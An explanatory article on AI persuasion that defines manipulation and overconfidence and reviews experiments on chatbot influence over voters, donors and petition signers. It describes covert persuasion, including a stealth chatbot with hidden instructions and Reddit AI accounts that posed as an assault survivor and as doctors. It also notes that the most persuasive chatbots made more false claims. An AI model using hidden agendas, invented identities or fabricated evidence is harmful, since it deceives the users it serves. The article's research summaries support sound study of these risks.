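# AI persuasion and people's overconfidence in judging AI content

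## What persuasion, manipulation and critical evaluation mean

In AI persuasion, an artificial intelligence system changes people's beliefs or behaviour. The system is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write text of its own. Researchers study AI persuasion by having people talk to a chatbot and measuring whether their views change. Related research examines how well people judge what these systems tell them and how well they know the limits of their own judgement. Overconfidence matters for persuasion because people who overrate their ability to check a claim have little reason to check it.

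*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, gives three reasons for treating AI persuasion as a new risk. A chatbot can change its approach mid-conversation in response to what the user writes. Long conversations allow influence to build up in steps too small to notice. And most of these conversations take place without human review. The paper also proposes a vocabulary for the field. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates that vocabulary with some changes and bases a large set of experiments on it.

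### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion is any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. With a chatbot, the intent may come from the company that trained it, the business or campaign that wrote its instructions, or a user who asks it for a convincing text to send to someone else. El-Sayed and colleagues add that the person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. Coercion forces a choice through threats or other pressure that the person cannot reasonably resist. Nudging leaves every option open but changes how the options are presented, for instance by making one the default.

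The main distinction within persuasion is between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias, stirring up fear out of proportion to the danger, or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but much manipulation involves no falsehood. Someone can make a friend feel guilty enough to lend money without telling him anything untrue.

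Sources differ on whether "persuasion" includes manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect, which excludes manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for both because real conversations mix the two, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. In most of this literature, a finding that "AI persuades" therefore doesn't show whether the AI gave people reasons, manipulated them, or did both.

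Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families: manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, and as pressure. Each has trouble with familiar examples. Most people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides nothing and tricks nobody. Quietly misleading someone is also manipulative, but it involves little pressure. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees. A definition based on the capacity to reason belongs to the first family, so it also has trouble with open pressure. This matters less for chatbots than for families or workplaces, because chatbots affect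 people mostly through information.

Nudges are hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. The surgeon must put the figure one way or the other, so some defenders of nudging argue that choosing the wording deliberately cannot be manipulation. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately shoves a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The same reply will matter for chatbots, which must select and order what they include in any answer.

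### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what people end up believing or doing, and process harm comes from how they were persuaded. In their scheme, only manipulation causes process harm. Damage to a person's autonomy or the soundness of their thinking counts as process harm even if they lose nothing else.

Even faultless reasoning can end badly. A parent may accept good arguments for a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Conversely, manipulation may benefit its target or fail to influence them at all. Many philosophers would still call the attempt a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something counts against it even where other considerations outweigh it. Cohen disagrees, regarding much everyday manipulation as a harmless way to ease social interaction,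 but hardly anyone holds that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

The distinction determines what regulators and testers look for. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which is an outcome test. Akbulut and colleagues argue that testing before release also needs a process test, because the model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe at that stage, and because manipulative behaviour might predict harmful outcomes. They measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how far its messages change beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). In their data, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

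### Three test cases

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and the chatbot's operator wants him to support the charge.

In one version the chatbot gives accurate and balanced evidence: what happened to traffic and air quality elsewhere, what the charge cost low-paid commuters, and where the studies conflict. If this changes his mind, it is rational persuasion on any of the definitions. However, El-Sayed and colleagues note that arguments in technical language the listener cannot follow amount to manipulation presented as reasoning. Giving each side equal space is also not balanced when the evidence leans heavily one way.

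In another version, the chatbot invents a survey in which most shopkeepers reported higher sales after such a charge began. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by what they are likely to do, and include "misrepresenting information" among the means, so the invented survey is manipulative whether or not anybody intended it. It is also deception if the operator told the chatbot to make up figures. But language models also produce false statements that nobody asked for. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a view on which a falsehood without premeditation or ill will is not deception, and Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their 2026 definitions of both deception and manipulation, so by those definitions an accidental falsehood may be neither. The distinction bears more on blame than on effect, because the man's reasoning suffers the same damage in both cases: he draws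 a sensible conclusion from a survey that does not exist.

The hardest case is a chatbot that states only true facts, all favoring one side. Suppose it tells a man that traffic fell in one city and the air improved in another, but never mentions the commuters. Each sentence would pass a fact-check, and the man can inspect and reject every reason. El-Sayed and colleagues define rationally persuasive outputs as those that rely on relevant facts or sound reasons. The chatbot's replies contain relevant facts, and the definition doesn't explicitly require all of them. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues also list "cherry-picking" as a mechanism of persuasion. They place it under changes to the choice environment, a group to which they assign only "some inherent process harm" and an intermediate rank of risk. They call such changes manipulative when the changes exploit biases to conceal or distract from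 the most relevant information. That condition is hard to apply to a single conversation, because someone must first decide which information was the most relevant.

Philosophical accounts disagree about whether the chatbot manipulates the man. Those that equate manipulation with bypassing reason tend to imply that it doesn't, since he thinks about everything it tells him. Moti Gorin's account tends to imply that it does. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which need not involve bypassing the target's rationality. For Michael Klenk, it is enough that the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the target, even if the failure isn't deliberate. A system fits that description fairly well if its makers tuned it to convince, with no regard to whether its selection of facts informs anyone. Robert Noggle's early version of the trickery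 account supports a similar conclusion, since it holds that attention goes wrong when it dwells too much on what matters less to the choice.

Disclosure is probably the most workable dividing line between persuasion and manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues include transparent goals in their description of rational persuasion. A barrister or a campaign leaflet openly gives one side, so the audience knows to look elsewhere for the other. A chatbot presented as a neutral adviser removes that warning. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, drew a comparable line in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that the models should avoid steering users with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, a trade-press summary of that version, the rules prohibited steering by selective emphasis and barred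 developers from presenting a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A person may still forget a warning or discount the message too little, but an outsider can at least check whether the operator gave one.

Measures of manipulation can also miss one-sided truth. Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model's replies used any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. Selective omission was not one of the eight, so a chatbot that only left things out would have scored zero.

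### Critical evaluation

Critical evaluation means checking whether a claim is true, whether it supports the conclusion, and what has been left out. A person can do one of these checks well and skip the others.

The first check exposes the invented survey if the man looks for it and finds nothing. The second check is whether the conclusion follows from the fact. Traffic may have fallen after a charge began, but if it fell just as much in cities without one, the fall is no argument for charging. The man needs some grasp of what would count as evidence to make this check, but the claim gives him a starting point. Unlike the first two checks, the third isn't prompted by anything in the text. He needs knowledge from outside the conversation to notice that the commuters are missing, and he may have to look for it. So someone can examine a one-sided case carefully, find every statement true and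 relevant, and still end up with a distorted picture.

Critical evaluation depends on the checks a person makes, not on whether they resist the message. Someone who makes all the checks and then agrees with a chatbot has still evaluated it critically, but rejecting everything a machine says doesn't count as critical evaluation. People can also feel that they have thought hard when they have made few checks, which is one source of overconfidence.

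### Overconfidence

Researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three separate errors, as Moore and Healy showed in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too highly against others, as when she believes her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is accurate. Researchers typically test for it by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile. In the studies Moore and Healy review, these ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

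The same person can make these errors in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their score but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their score but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't depend on vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a prior expectation of her score, *m*, and a gut feeling about how it went, *y*. Because the gut feeling is unreliable, her best estimate of her score is a weighted average, *αm* + (1 − *α*)*y*, with *α* between zero and one. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to *m*. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, but the quiz was very hard and everyone, including her, scored 2. She might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, which overestimates her own score while wrongly ranking her below them.

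A finding that people "are overconfident" about spotting AI errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form of overconfidence the researchers measured, how hard the task was, and how the questions were asked. Most studies of overestimation ask people how sure they are of each answer. For example, a study might ask whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely the person thinks she is to be right, from 50% to 100%. Someone who is too sure is overrating both her performance and the precision of her knowledge, and researchers cannot separate the two from her rating. Asking people to estimate how many questions they got right in a whole set reduces the problem. Ratings of each answer are still useful for measuring calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A person who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers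 is well calibrated if about eighty of them are correct.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Nobody can observe what a person would have believed if they had not talked to a chatbot. Reported influence, which is what people say when asked whether or how much the AI influenced them, is at best an informed guess about this. Experiments estimate what people would have believed by comparing those who talked to the chatbot with those who did not.

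Participants usually begin by rating their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk with the AI or to do something else as a control group, and everyone rates the statement again afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and other traits, so a final difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the conversation. The measured influence is the difference between the groups' average final ratings. If the AI group averages 60 and the control group 52, the influence is 8 points, which many papers call percentage points. That term is exact for yes-or-no outcomes. If 20% of the control group and 26% of the AI group sign a petition, the difference is 6 percentage points, which could also be reported as a 30% increase.

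An average shift in opinion doesn't show how many people moved. A ten-point average may mean that everyone shifted a little or that one person in five shifted by fifty points and the rest not at all. Simon compares a ten-point change to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

To compare studies with different scales, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 25, a gap of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group scores higher than about 66% of the control group.

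In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, about a third of the participants read information cards instead of talking to the model, and the cards also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and the result could be quite different against a group that read nothing. Participants may have responded to sound arguments, to manipulative cues or to both, and the design cannot show which. For that reason, the researchers call their outcome "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy.

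Many researchers also preregister their studies, which means they publish their hypotheses, number of participants and planned analysis before collecting data. A researcher with twenty possible outcomes and several ways to analyse each will nearly always find a striking result somewhere. A dated plan lets readers check whether the published result is the one the researchers set out to test.

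## How far AI changes beliefs and actions, in experiments and in ordinary use

In controlled experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot usually moves people's political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten. Researchers pay the participants and choose the subject, whereas in ordinary life people pick their own subjects and can stop reading whenever they like. An eight-week experiment published in November 2026 came closer to these everyday conditions and found about a tenth of the effect that a single assigned conversation had on similar people.

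### Voters, policies and campaign advertisements

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during the 2024 US presidential campaign and the 2025 campaigns in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates, and told participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a news report on the work, Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, people who backed a rival of the chatbot's candidate moved by up to ten points. Americans' opinions of Trump and Harris were probably more settled, which would explain the smaller figure.

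David Rand, a senior author, also reported how many respondents changed their answer about how they would vote if the election were held that day. About one in ten did so in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States. Rand cautioned that stating an intention is not the same as voting. Some people also change their answers between any two surveys, so these shares overstate the chatbots' influence unless they exclude people who would have switched anyway.

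Lin and colleagues judged their effects to be larger than those of political advertisements, but they took the figures for advertisements from older experiments on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two directly. They recruited 12,988 people in August 2025. Some discussed with a chatbot whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while others watched a 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate arguing for the policy. Compared with a group that watched something unrelated, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5.

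These percentage points measure the share of people who crossed into support, so they aren't comparable with Lin's points on a 100-point scale. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" has shifted only a little but counts as a convert. The chatbot also made its case at greater length than the video. It typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. A campaign can use the result to learn which medium moves more of the people who sit through it, but the result doesn't show that the chatbot argued better than the person in the video.

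The same researchers ran a second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and newer models, this time having each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view on tuition fees or the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8), but the margins of error overlap heavily. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are much more precise, and Claude's lead over Grok on that issue, 16.7 points to 10.7, is too large to put down to chance. GPT-5 and Gemini were too close to each other to rank.

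The instructions mattered as much as the model, so a ranking of models is less informative than it looks. Half of the chatbots had instructions simply to persuade, and half had instructions to persuade with information. GPT-5 moved people by 20.4 points with the simple instructions but only 11.0 with the information instructions, while Claude moved them by 17.4 and 20.3 points respectively. With the instructions that worked better for it, each model moved people by about 20 points. The models hardly varied in their willingness to persuade, and across both experiments Chen and colleagues recorded only one conversation in which a model, Claude, declined to take a side.

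Chatbots can shift opinions outside party politics too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used them both to raise and lower people's belief in conspiracy theories.

### Contests with skilled persuaders

A 60-second video is a weak comparison for AI persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the best human persuaders they could hire. Most of the researchers were at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. The control group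 chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders came from several groups. The random laypeople were ordinary members of an online survey panel. The tournament winners came out of a three-week knockout contest among 1,154 laypeople, which the researchers held to find out whether some amateurs are unusually good at persuasion. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policies they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

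| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Policies seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinion by an average of about 13 points. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Even the best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

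The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, look up how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

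Coaching had not closed the gap between the debaters and the AI, but when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about a minute and a half to write each one. The AI's advantage therefore depended on how much it could write in the time available, so the result applies less well to phone calls or doorstep conversations, where nobody can take in 300 words at a glance.

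Some of the rules also limited the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, while campaign staff who send texts for a living can do both. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

### From opinions to actions

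People can agree with a chatbot without giving anything up, so the same team ran a further experiment with real money. Participants talked about Save the Children either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for that charity over seven years. Each participant could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

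Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, though in the first version of their paper, in June 2026, they wrote "nearly" three times. Neither ratio is precise, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is better established, at 11 to 18 pence. However, participants were giving away a small windfall, and people may respond differently when giving away their own savings.

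In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had 14,779 British adults talk with AI models about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. In one experiment, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In another, which used different persuasion strategies, they raised it by 19.7 points.

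The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three types of conversation. Across those 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These correlations compare chatbots with each other, so a person's opinion may still affect whether that person signs.

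The data rule out a strong link between changing opinions and producing signatures, but not a moderate one. With only eight strategies to compare, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any link harder to detect.

Two other findings from the petition experiments also suggest that changing people's opinions is separate from getting them to act. Of the eight strategies tested, instructing the AI to give information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI choose freely among all the techniques. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while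 the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons may sign simply because the AI asks, and a study that measures only opinions would miss that effect.

### How long the effects last

Most of these effects fade. Rand said that about a third of the U.S. effect remained after a month, and about half in a related British study.

The longest follow-up comes from the contests with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed a policy rated it again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared when participants received a new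 £1 bonus four and a half months later.

A shift of two points after ten months is small, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes. Its persistence also makes it less likely that participants were merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would remember to keep up the pretence. Only an experiment with repeated exposure can show whether a long series of conversations would have a much larger effect or whether the later ones would add nothing.

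### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tests whether the large effects found in surveys persist outside them. Joshua Kalla had also worked on the comparison of frontier models, which found such effects. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A comparison group used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions. The overt group also used the version without hidden instructions, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

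The single overt conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted them by 0.034. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the overt group ended up further toward the chatbot's side than about 64% of the comparison group. For the stealth group, the figure is about 51%, where 50% would mean no effect. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the overt conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and stealth persuasion shifted them by 1.

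The overt group makes the null result much more informative, because its shift of 21 points shows that these participants could be persuaded on this policy. That shift is close to the average of 20.3 points that Chen and colleagues measured for chatbots on tuition fees. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

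What the result shows depends on how often participants brought up the policy. The hidden instructions had no effect until a user raised the subject, and many people can go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy to a chatbot. If only one participant in ten heard the arguments, and each of them moved as far as people in the overt group, the stealth group's average would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla measured. But the same average could arise if nearly everyone heard the arguments and they had almost no effect.

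Either way, a chatbot that discusses a policy only when it comes up has little influence. If people rarely heard the arguments, an operator could increase the effect by having the chatbot steer conversations toward the policy, though this might annoy users or make them suspicious. Steering would gain the operator nothing if the arguments failed even when people heard them.

Timing may also account for part of the gap. The overt conversation came at the end of the experiment, so its effect probably had little time to fade before the final survey, while any effect the stealth chatbot had in the first week had nearly two months to fade. A survey a month later might have shown a smaller gap between the two groups, mostly because the effect of the overt conversation would have faded.

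The stealth effect is also too small to measure precisely. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. The true effect could therefore be zero or perhaps two or three times the estimate, but it could not be anywhere near 0.36.

The experiment covered a single economic policy, which is not the kind of topic people most need help with. An undecided voter may well ask a chatbot about the candidates in the last week of a campaign, and a shopper who opens a store's chatbot has already brought up the subject the seller cares about. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) that people chose sponsored e-books more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when it only placed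 them in view.

### People who ask for advice

Someone who asks for advice wants to be influenced, at least up to a point. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial run in July 2026 with about 4,000 Americans. Some received figures on past inflation, some talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, some did both, and some did neither. Most of those who talked to the assistant asked about their household budgets, and it generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending.

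People's understanding of economics, their explanations of inflation and their uncertainty about it were largely unchanged after the conversations. As with the petitions, the AI affected what people did but had little effect on what they believed. The trial shows that five minutes of advice can affect real decisions when the advice concerns something the person has to decide anyway. It isn't evidence of manipulation, because nobody had told the assistant to push a particular line. The researchers assigned these conversations, and people who seek advice on their own may follow it more closely or may already have made up their minds.

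An eight-week experiment also provides little evidence about someone who has confided in the same chatbot for years. Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that texts between people who know each other can be unusually effective. If trust in a chatbot grows in a similar way, the effects of a long relationship could exceed any reported in this section. Familiarity might also teach people where a chatbot tends to go wrong.

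How much AI persuades people in ordinary political use depends partly on how chatbots answer political questions. Surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for information about elections at 8% to 40%, depending on the wording of the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on CITP Blog, which is published by a technology policy centre at Princeton University. For the post, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections to Congress. They asked once with the memory feature on, so that ChatGPT could draw on their earlier conversations, and once with it off.

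ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, its answers leaned slightly more toward the user's own party, by about 0.1 standard deviations. The lean came from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. They call these results preliminary, and they used two AI models to rate the slant. They measured only ChatGPT's answers, so the effect on users' opinions is unknown. A slant toward the user's own side would presumably strengthen existing views more than it would change anyone's side, and an experiment designed to detect people changing sides would miss that effect.

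### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and he expects this to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future. He cites an earlier estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing to generate, yet using one saves only a quarter to a half of the total, so finding people who will listen must account for most of the remaining cost.

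CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes firms in the 2026 midterms that load a candidate's speeches and press releases into a chatbot and have it text voters, sometimes to find out what they care about and sometimes to change their minds. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, said it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If each conversation moved a voter by ten points, as in the better experiments, the average effect would be little more than a tenth of a point per text.

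The calculation underestimates the method in one respect. People who reply to a campaign's texts are probably more sympathetic than average, and the petition experiments suggest that a chatbot can most easily prompt sympathetic people to act. A campaign that wants volunteers or higher turnout might get more from 35,000 friendly conversations than from a much larger number of hostile ones. Nobody has published a controlled test of whether these texts changed votes or turnout. In most states, the campaigns didn't have to tell voters that they were texting with an AI.

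Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects of AI persuasion should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use models that beat champion debaters. He finds no evidence of such effects and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world.

The midterms of 3 November 2026 seem to support his view. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements had risen from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Most of the advertisements supported Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, won even though one of these advertisements showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon. Foreign operations struggled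 to be seen. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention on the social network X from one another.

However, an election result is a poor test of persuasion because there is no second election without the advertisements to compare it with. Republicans might have lost by more without them. Most of the advertisements were also altered or absurd videos, which have little in common with a patient conversation about policy. Some chatbots did hold conversations, but few voters replied, and an effect of a point or two among those voters would not be visible in the national results. The lack of visible effects therefore rules out dramatic effects, but not small ones. Kalla's experiment, published eight days after Tadepalli's essay, is much better evidence for part of Tadepalli's case because it had a control group.

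### Where people already pay attention

The best reply to the attention argument is that some audiences are already paying attention. Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In an experiment that came to light in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post 1,783 comments there over about four months without telling anyone. In their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they said one motive was the fear that malicious actors could use such systems to manipulate public opinion. The forum's rules banned undisclosed bots. Its moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation, and the researchers dropped the study after the backlash.

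On the forum, a poster awards a "delta" to a commenter who has changed or seriously challenged their view. The AI accounts earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers reported a success rate of 18% when the AI tailored its comments to personal details inferred from a poster's history and 17% when it didn't, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The AI success rates seem inconsistent with the raw numbers, because 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is just under 8%. The higher figures presumably use a different count, such as successes per discussion.

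A delta is also a self-report. The poster says publicly that an argument persuaded them, on a site where saying so is good manners. The human commenters were not a randomly assigned comparison group either, and they may have chosen different discussions or put in less effort. The experiment is good evidence that AI comments could compete for approval among people who had asked to be challenged, but much weaker evidence of how far anyone's opinion moved, or for how long.

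The AI accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and others posed as doctors and lawyers. The moderators released an archive of the comments, and a 2026 content analysis found that more than two-thirds of them adopted an identity or appealed to the reader's identity. Nearly all claimed some kind of authority. They cited outside sources more than human arguments on the forum did, and relied less on experience. The invented identities count as manipulation under the definitions that El-Sayed and colleagues use. It isn't possible to tell from the archive whether the lies earned the deltas or whether honest versions of the same arguments would have done as well.

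Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, so a company that runs a popular one, or anyone who gained control of its instructions, could try to spread an opinion without sending millions of texts in the hope of an answer. Kalla's stealth chatbot is the closest test of this so far, and it suggests that people's attention to a chatbot doesn't automatically extend to the subject its operator cares about. But an effect of one percentage point on a policy question, if it is real and holds across a hundred million users, would amount to a million people, and an operator could pursue many subjects at once.

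## What makes AI arguments persuasive, and whether truth has an advantage

A chatbot might persuade people because it holds a conversation, runs on a large model, was trained to persuade, knows something about the person, or uses a good rhetorical technique. It might also persuade by supplying more information than a human speaker can. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured these causes separately. It found that instructions to supply information increased persuasion more than personal data or a tenfold increase in model size did, and that the versions of a chatbot that persuaded best also tended to make more false claims.

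### Conversation, size, training and personal data

The study consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured their persuasive effect on a 100-point scale against a control group. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant to estimate how much each added to the effect.

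| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
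| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |

Conversation made the largest difference, although a short written message also had a substantial effect. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers measured size by the computing power used in a model's main training. Among open models, which they had all trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in computing power made models 1.8 points more persuasive. They found no clear relationship among commercial models. Two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing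 power. The releases differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. OpenAI doesn't publish its methods, so nobody outside the company can tell which change made the newer release more persuasive or whether the company intended it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods of making models more persuasive. The first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The second used a separate scoring model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.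 Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

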